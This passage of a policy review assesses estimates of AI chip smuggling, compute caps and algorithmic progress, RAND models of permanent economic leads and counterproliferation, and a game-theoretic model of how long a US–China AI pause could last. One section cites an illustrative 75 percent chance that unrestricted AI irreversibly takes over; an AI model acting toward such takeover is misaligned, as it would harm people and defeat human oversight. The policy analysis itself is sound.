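Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains. These come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90 percent of them from two cases. Epoch AI then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the number of chips each sells.

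The first estimate depends most on the detection rate. If 200,000 of the missing chips reached China and investigators found 80 percent of all smuggled chips, the total smuggled was 250,000. If they found 25 percent, the total was 800,000, and if they found 10 percent, it was 2 million. Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25 percent, which it chose partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

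The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, which produces a narrower interval than either method alone. The narrower interval is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent, but some of the same cases contribute to both.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is similar, at 169,000. But Epoch AI took much of its gray-market calculation from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. The main improvement in the evidence since 2025 is that more smuggling cases have been documented.

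Neither estimate covers the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them was largely legal until the United States issued a new rule in November 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send chips to a data center that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that the old rules allowed data centers serving Chinese customers to multiply in countries such as Singapore. Data from before the new rule therefore describe a control with a large legal gap, and may not predict how the new rule will work.

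The evidence on whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's is also mixed. CNAS found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that domestic chips had since come to dominate the Chinese market. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei still can't catch up with Nvidia. Both can be true. Two governments have closed the Chinese market to Nvidia, so Chinese chipmakers can dominate it without making enough chips, or good enough ones, to meet its needs.

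A rival can also make progress without getting more chips. The Atlantic Council points to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one, and to Chinese companies that reach American models through subsidiaries in Singapore. If these methods work well, an estimate based only on chips will overstate how much withholding chips delays a rival.

### Do researchers need many chips to find better algorithms?

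The delays in the table assume that China's algorithms improve as fast as they would have without controls. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some support for this assumption. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and used the original papers to estimate how much compute the experiments behind each one took. He then counted how many of these experiments researchers could have run under a compute cap.

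Barnett considers two kinds of cap, one on the total number of operations and one on how much hardware a researcher can use at once. The difference matters for some innovations. Testing ZeRO, a method of dividing training among many chips, took hardly any operations but as much hardware as about 50 H100s. The transformer, the design behind most language models, took less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100, though researchers had to run the hardware for longer.

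Two very strict caps, one equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 and the other set at eight H100s, would each have blocked only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already. By his measure, the new rule on rented chips is very loose, since a data center just below its threshold has more than 90 times as many chips as his eight-H100 cap allows.

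Barnett's choice of cases could lead him to underestimate how much compute innovation takes. He counted only ideas that worked, and only the experiments in the papers that introduced them. If researchers try nine bad ideas for every good one, and each test uses the same amount of compute, finding the good one takes ten times as much compute as its paper reports. The idea may then need another test on a large model before a company will risk using it. The sample also leaves out later stages of training and the methods that leading companies keep secret.

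On the other hand, Barnett's count may overstate what a cap would block. He expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and look for ideas that take less compute to test.

He also counts every innovation equally. Suppose each of the 18 innovations that survive a cap improves efficiency by 5 percent, and each of the 18 that it blocks would have improved it by 30 percent. The survivors give a 2.4-fold gain, but the blocked ones would have given a further 112-fold gain. A cap that blocks half of the innovations would then prevent about 84 percent of the progress, measured in doublings. If the innovations that need little compute were the valuable ones, the same cap would hardly matter. The scale-dependent gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are a reason to worry that the blocked innovations are the more valuable ones.

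The finding may also become outdated, because the compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, and a cap of eight H100s would block far more than half of innovations. Barnett himself says that caps at the 2028 level might slow progress.

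### When does a lead become permanent?

The same delay can matter much more later in a takeoff than near the start. In Li and colleagues' example of explosive growth, a developer three months ahead has software 1.7 times as good as its rival's near the start, but about 15 times as good a year later. The lead is worth even more if the leader can use it to stay ahead permanently. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models the conditions under which this could happen.

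The model follows two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. One is in the quality of their AI, one in how widely they deploy it, and one in hardware. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means parity and 1 means that the leader is ahead by a factor of 2.7. While there is enough hardware, and once any initial advantage has faded, the gaps in technology (x) and deployment (z) change according to

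dx/dt = a x + b z

dz/dt = c x − d z

- a is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster than the follower can.
- b is how much the leader learns from deploying AI more widely.
- c is how much better technology increases deployment.
- d is how quickly the follower catches up in deployment.

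(Sytsma uses λ and β for some of these, but they mean something different in the research equation.)

The lead fades only if a is negative and (−a) × d is greater than b × c, meaning that the follower catches up faster than technology and deployment reinforce each other. Suppose a is −0.2 and d is 0.2, so (−a) × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is only 0.01, and the lead eventually halves about every seven years. If b and c are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09, and the lead eventually doubles about every seven years. So a leader can stay ahead permanently even if its rival copies its technology and there is no intelligence explosion.

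Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The lead grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | The lead grows if extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Slow investment** | The condition is the same, but the income gap opens more slowly | The lead grows through the same cycle of income and hardware, with added delays |

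Scarce hardware makes a permanent lead less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the example above, with c at 0.3, the lead grows once b is above 0.13. When hardware is scarce, plausible values from Sytsma's ranges raise that threshold to about 0.6. The leader then has to turn extra income into hardware, hardware into deployment, and deployment into better technology.

### Why 79 percent is not the chance of dominance

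Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the technology gap on itself (a) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Low end: how fast research goes out of date. High end: estimates for an intelligence explosion |
| Learning from deployment (b) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Effect of technology on deployment (c) | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
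| Catching up in deployment (d) | 0.09 to 0.36 | Spread of smartphones |
| Catching up in hardware | 0.10 to 0.37 | Time to build chip factories and data centers |
| Effect of the income gap on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's cloud spending to wartime mobilization |

The gap kept widening in about 79 percent of the runs, an outcome Sytsma calls a "decisive economic advantage". In 51 percent of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 28 percent where the gap kept widening, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

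These shares depend heavily on the range for a. Any positive value makes the gap widen, and 62.5 percent of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 is positive, so the choice of range accounts for most of the 79 percent. Like other shares of runs, the 79 percent is a probability only if someone believes the ranges. The next table shows how the results change when the same runs are weighted differently.

| Chance that a is positive | Gap keeps widening | 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
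|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 79% | 51% |
| 30% | 61% | 27% |
| 10% | 49% | 13% |
| 0% | 44% | 5% |

The high end of the range for a also treats a fixed yearly increase as a growth rate. Sytsma starts from estimates of how much faster software would improve if only the leader had automated its AI research, and calculates that the technology gap would widen by about 0.5 a year. But setting a to 0.5 in the model makes the gap widen each year by half its current size. These rates are equal only when the gap is 1. If the gap starts at 1 and widens by a steady 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 400 times as good as the follower's after ten years. With a at 0.5, that ratio is a number with 65 digits. The leader's advantage in research speed would also end once the follower automated its own research, but the model keeps a constant.

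Sytsma's report claims that lasting dominance is possible under a wide range of assumptions, and that there is more than one way to reach it. The equations support both claims, but Sytsma says plainly that the results aren't a forecast and that dominance isn't inevitable. The equations also support the advice to watch how strongly deployment, income and technology reinforce each other, because a large but shrinking lead may matter less than a small, growing one.

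Sytsma also states that the equations themselves are a simplification. If a follower caught up faster when it was further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a large but finite size.

### What happens when the follower intervenes?

Sytsma also tests whether the follower can prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on how fast the leader can expand its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" makes it harder for the leader to sell its AI in other countries.

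| Intervention | 100-fold gap avoided if a is positive | 100-fold gap avoided if a is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial seems to work well unless there is an intelligence explosion. But the last column comes from only about 80 runs, and Sytsma chose the strength of each intervention. Strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, so a run that starts with *a* at 0.25 still has it at 0.19, and the lead keeps growing. A control that halved *a* might work much better, or might be impossible. We can't tell from the table, because nobody measured how much real controls change *a*.

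Acting early helped more than acting forcefully in many runs. When strong denial began early, it prevented the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the runs where a was positive. The benefit of acting early is less sensitive to the exact numbers, because a self-reinforcing gap is easier to stop while it is small. However, a government that acts early has less evidence that the lead would have lasted.

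None of these percentages applies to American export controls on China, because in the simulation the follower acts against the leader. Reversing the roles wouldn't fix this, because in the equations scarce hardware limits how far the leader can pull ahead in deployment, but not how much AI the follower can deploy. If the leader cut off all of the follower's chips, the follower would still catch up at the same rate d. The model is useful for studying what a lead is worth once a country has it, but it would need a different equation to estimate how much of a lead export controls can create.

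### Keeping a capability from many actors

A government may also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, criminals or hostile states that are far behind the leaders. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models this as a problem of supply and demand. Each actor weighs a capability's value to it against the cost. As chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, the cost falls, and more actors find it worth paying. The gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the authorities are willing to allow widens, so the authorities have to stop more of them and may eventually be unable to sustain the effort.

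In an invented example, ten actors want a capability today, and the authorities spend $10 million a year to stop them but can afford $100 million. The cost of the capability falls threefold a year, and each threefold fall triples the number of actors who want it.

| Policy | Time until enforcement costs too much |
|---|---|
| Enforcement costs rise in proportion to the number of actors | 2.1 years |
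| The same, with a control that triples the cost of the capability | 3.1 years |
| Enforcement costs rise with the square root of the number of actors | 4.2 years |
| The same, with a control that triples the cost of the capability | 5.2 years |

The control causes a delay of exactly one year in either case, because costs fall enough in a year to cancel its effect. If costs fell only 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be 2.7 years. Making enforcement cheaper helps more here, perhaps by checking a few chip factories instead of every owner of chips.

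The framework's main conclusions don't depend on these numbers. If the cost of a capability keeps falling and its value doesn't, a control will weaken even if the policy stays the same. If the cost falls by a steady percentage, any one-time increase in cost delays access for only a limited time. These claims are about direction and hold for any starting cost, but applying them to real controls requires further assumptions. If algorithmic progress approached a limit, the cost might stop falling while enforcement was still affordable. Better defenses could also make the capability less valuable to an attacker. RAND is right to say only that export controls *may* not provide permanent containment.

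According to Sytsma, such a regime collapses only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. A government can therefore preserve the regime by preventing either of those two, even if it can't change the third. Sytsma also recommends using the time gained from controls to protect the other things an attacker needs to cause harm with AI. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory equipment and materials, which could remain scarce after the AI has spread.

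Enforcement can also harm people who aren't dangerous. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe an American order in June 2026 that required Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading, but one badly targeted order doesn't show that every control must fail.

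The model fits small buyers better than it fits China. Raising the price deters a buyer for whom the capability is barely worth buying. A state that considers AI essential to its economy and military will probably pay three times as much, so the control has to limit how many chips it can get, no matter what it pays.

### The case for and against export controls

Supporters and critics of compute controls often argue about different steps in the forecast. Critics can cite Barnett as evidence that a rival with few chips can still find better algorithms. Supporters can accept that and reply that the rival still needs chips to train and run its models. The table at the start of this section shows delays of three to seven months even under the assumption that the controls have no effect on algorithms.

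American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's show how adaptation can make up for a lack of compute. These models show that a company can build a very capable model with limited chips, but not what the same company would have built with more. Supporters of compute controls face the same problem when they point to a gap between American and Chinese models, because China might have been behind even without controls.

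The same article says that Western controls during the Cold War delayed the Soviet bloc in acquiring technology but didn't stop it. Critics see this as a failure, but someone who expects a short and decisive takeoff could see it as a success, since a well-timed delay may be all a government needs. RAND's model of a permanent lead supports the possibility of such a takeoff, and its counterproliferation model supports the expectation that the delay will run out, but neither model estimates when these things would happen.

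Critics also raise problems that none of the three studies includes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and that smuggling is only one reason. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the worry that strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology that could eventually surpass America's. It argues that supporters of strict controls underestimate this harm, but also that those who want to export American technology everywhere are wrong. A control could therefore delay China by five months now and still leave it with more chips in ten years than it would have had without the control. Testing this would require a model with an equation for how fast China's chip industry grows with and without American competition.

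CNAS says smuggling has probably undermined the controls significantly and recommends stronger enforcement. In the example at the start, stopping all smuggling would have lengthened the delay from about five months to seven. Whether two more months justify the expense depends on how fast AI is advancing at the time and what the government would do with the extra time.

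## How far can a model predict the life of an agreement to pause AI?

A government can offer to pause AI development if its rival does too, instead of withholding chips from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such an agreement could last between two powers that don't trust each other. In the main example, both countries gain from the pause until month 18.9, after which the burden of inspections outweighs the benefit of the pause. The decimal is false precision because none of the inputs was measured, and the reasoning behind the date is more useful than the date itself.

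### The plan behind the model

Gan wants to test a scenario called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project released it in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act together. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

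The two governments reach their agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies may then train stronger models up to a shared ceiling, which the governments raise together. In 2035 the governments pause development at the level of top human experts and spend five years using AI of that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

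Companies keep building data centers throughout the Plan A scenario. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, defends this choice on the grounds that more compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, and that inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms. It also admits that the extra chips would make a race faster and more dangerous if the agreement broke down.

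### Why the follower needs a year to catch up

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying becomes less useful as the gap closes, so if the leader pauses, it stays ahead for more than six months.

Suppose the leader is 40 points ahead on some scale of capability. Each month, the follower gains 1 point from its own research and closes 10 percent of the gap by copying, which adds 4 points in the first month. If the leader stops, the follower takes about 16 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap shrinks. Dividing the gap by the first month's gain of 5 points would put the lead at only eight months.

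In the model's main example, the leader is six months ahead and the follower takes 12 months to catch up. If both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again on the first day, the leader has 12 months to find out and respond (its response window).

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret program that starts a year later does its own research twice as fast. The visible gap between the countries hasn't changed, but the window is now 8.6 months.

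### When monitoring costs too much

To get from a shorter window to an end date, Gan assigns each country a value for four outcomes:

- Both countries pause: 2.5
- The country cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time: 3.2
- Both countries race: 1.0
- The country waits while its rival advances: 0.6

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. If the probability of catching a cheat in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, and it stops being attractive once p reaches 32 percent. Halving the time inspectors have to catch a cheat doubles the monitoring needed to reach 32 percent.

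Each country pays for that monitoring. Since pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay more than 1.5.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9.

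"Enough monitoring" is a low standard here, because a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The agreement holds only because cheating isn't worth the risk at those odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10 percent would require monitoring that costs 5.2 on the first day, more than three times what either country would pay.

The agreement may also fail much earlier. Racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation would be better, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Gan describes the dates as limits given the stated inputs, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

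### Where the inputs come from

Several of the model's targets come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, rather than from its Plan A. To illustrate one proposal, the post imagines a panel of risk assessors who estimate that an unrestricted takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over, which regulation could reduce to about 40 percent. AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about them. Its own estimates are that America leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted.

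| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an unrestricted takeoff | 18 months | Taken from the post on regulation |
| Chance of catastrophe, unrestricted | 75% | Taken from the post on regulation |
| Chance of catastrophe, regulated | 40% | Taken from the post on regulation |
| Follower's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | Based on estimates in the post on regulation |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed |
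| Effect of fourfold compute on research speed | Twofold | Assumed |
| Values of the four outcomes | 2.5, 3.2, 1.0, 0.6 | Calculated from assumed stakes, costs and risks |
| Price of monitoring | 27 per expected finding a month | Assumed |
| Safety knowledge gained each month | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |
| Share of the gap closed by copying each month | 10.6% | Fitted to the lag and catch-up time |
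| Copying as a share of the follower's initial progress | 81% | Calculated from the fit |

The model's assumption that compute grows fourfold a year is the one closest to a measured value, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The model matches its targets only because Gan solved for the parameters that would produce them.

The 81 percent follows from two judgments, that the follower is six months behind and that it would need 12 months to catch up. Gan says it is "not directly measured", so it is not a finding about how much Chinese AI owes to copying. In a simpler version of the model, the share would be 94 percent with a lead of four months and 58 percent with a lead of eight. Both leads are within the range that the post on regulation gives.

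The 75 percent doesn't affect the month 18.9 result, because Gan chose lower risks of catastrophe for the main example: 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if they race. If the risks are instead calculated from the 75 percent, the risk in a race rises to 80 percent. Each country gains 3 from a race that both survive, and racing costs it 0.8 either way, so a race has an average value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. Waiting is worth at least 0, so a leader that discovered a secret program would do nothing, and the follower would know that. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the threat to restart becomes believable. Cooperation is then worthwhile until month 10.4. If an unrestricted takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the countries have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement stops being worthwhile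 at month 0.1.

The estimated benefit of a pause also depends on when the danger is assumed to end. If all danger ends once either country reaches the top-expert level, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If the other country's takeoff remains dangerous until it reaches that level too, the chance after the same pause is 79 percent.

### How far the date moves

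Gan reports how the last worthwhile month changes under many other assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never pays |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower copies less and catches up in 9.1 months | 8.0 |
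| The leader expects 60 percent of the control after a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
| The leader could also win by cheating, in a window that shrinks | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| An unrestricted takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

(The 31.8 is where the three-year pause is so close to its end that a secret program couldn't catch up in time, so the model stops there.)

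The length of the takeoff, which forecasters often debate, has little effect on how long the agreement lasts. The price of monitoring can rule the agreement out or extend it by more than a year, and nobody has measured that price. The follower's catch-up time is nearly as important. The source's figure is "approximately a year", and taking that to mean nine months rather than twelve shortens the agreement by more than half.

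Similar rivals have less time. Suppose the two countries are equal, and a secret program wins once it has made as much progress as would take 12 months at the start of the pause. After d months of pause, it needs

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months

After one year this is 7.0 months, and after two years it is 3.9, compared with 8.6 and 5.7 in the main example. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 12.4. If a head start equivalent to six months is enough to win, the agreement is never worthwhile.

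### What the direction depends on

The prediction that a pause becomes harder to sustain over time is much more secure than any prediction of when it will end. Gan proves that if the compute available for cheating keeps growing and everything else stays the same, the follower's catch-up time falls toward zero. If the price of monitoring stays fixed, then monitoring becomes too expensive in a long enough pause, however low that price is.

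Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal game. In Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so if the agreement collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast as one in 2030. But Forethought makes the same assumption as the model, that a cheat could use the accumulated chips, so its similar conclusion doesn't test that assumption.

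Several changes to the assumptions would stop the clock or turn it back.

**A cap on compute**, under which neither country added chips, would keep the window at 12 months. Forethought leans toward this option, with a ban on building chips and chip factories while software improves slowly. The disadvantage is that better software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does.

Just slowing the growth of compute would help a great deal. According to Forethought, compute in Plan A grows only about 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034, rather than fourfold. If the formula for equal rivals uses these rates and still starts with a 12-month window, the last worthwhile month moves from 12.4 to between 22 and 60. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, which is the top of that range.

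In the model, a country that cheats uses its whole research program, which gets more compute every month. In Plan A, inspectors watch nearly all existing chips and every new one, so a secret program would have only the 1.5 percent of existing chips that are unaccounted for, and that stock wouldn't grow. *Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that such a program would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, though *Additional research for Plan A* calls the model behind that calculation a best guess with substantial uncertainty. The first model's timeline would then apply mainly to a country that fools the inspectors inside the audited data centers.

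If the price of monitoring fell by 17 percent over two years, the agreement would still be worth its cost at month 24. Late in a long pause, the window shrinks by about half each year, so a price that halved every year would fall about as fast. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that near-term research and government policy can make verification cheaper.

Monitoring might also get more expensive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that inspectors need to be more thorough as the number of chips grows. If 10,000 hidden chips are enough to be dangerous, inspectors have to account for 99 percent of a million chips but 99.9 percent of ten million. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and not harms such as leaks of sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial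 Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a different treaty, acknowledges that verification could cause such leaks.

The model counts any overtaking of the paused leader as a victory. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of the 36-month pause and the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends. The follower gets ahead, but then it no longer benefits from copying the leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top-expert level first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. How soon the follower overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

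Plan A puts new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each side can easily reach the other's compute. If the agreement fails, most of the new compute is supposed to be destroyed. Suppose this harsher punishment reduces the value of getting caught, for a cheat, from 1.0 to 0. The critical window then falls from 6.9 months to 4.4, and keeping the agreement is better than cheating until about month 31.

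Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. The victim would have to destroy its own data centers along with the cheat's, and eventually most of both countries' new industry, while the cheat might already have copied its AI elsewhere. If the threat isn't believable, it doesn't extend the agreement's life.

### Can the model date the end of Plan A?

Gan calls the result a test that Plan A must pass, but the model covers a different pause, which lasts 36 months and begins when AI can automate coding. Plan A pauses for five years at the top-expert level, where the model's scale of capability ends. By 2035 the countries would also have published their research for years, and China would have a much larger share of the world's compute than it has now. Both changes would bring the countries closer to the case of equal rivals, in which the agreement ends sooner. On the other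 hand, compute would be growing much more slowly than the model assumes. Nobody has run the model with all these changes together.

Plan A's own forecast is also a judgment. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be 19 percent in the first three years and 29 percent in the first five.

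Past treaties give some idea of how long a pause agreement might last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, while the nuclear agreement with Iran survived barely two years. Rising inspection costs didn't end either one. The model leaves out elections, wars and changes of leader, and it doesn't let the countries renegotiate. Gan expects that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder.

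Negotiators can still use the direction of the effect when they write the terms. In the main example, a rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within a year is just strict enough on the first day. By month 12, a secret program can catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who find it after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late. If both sides keep adding chips, the deadline has to get shorter during the pause, or the pause has to end sooner.
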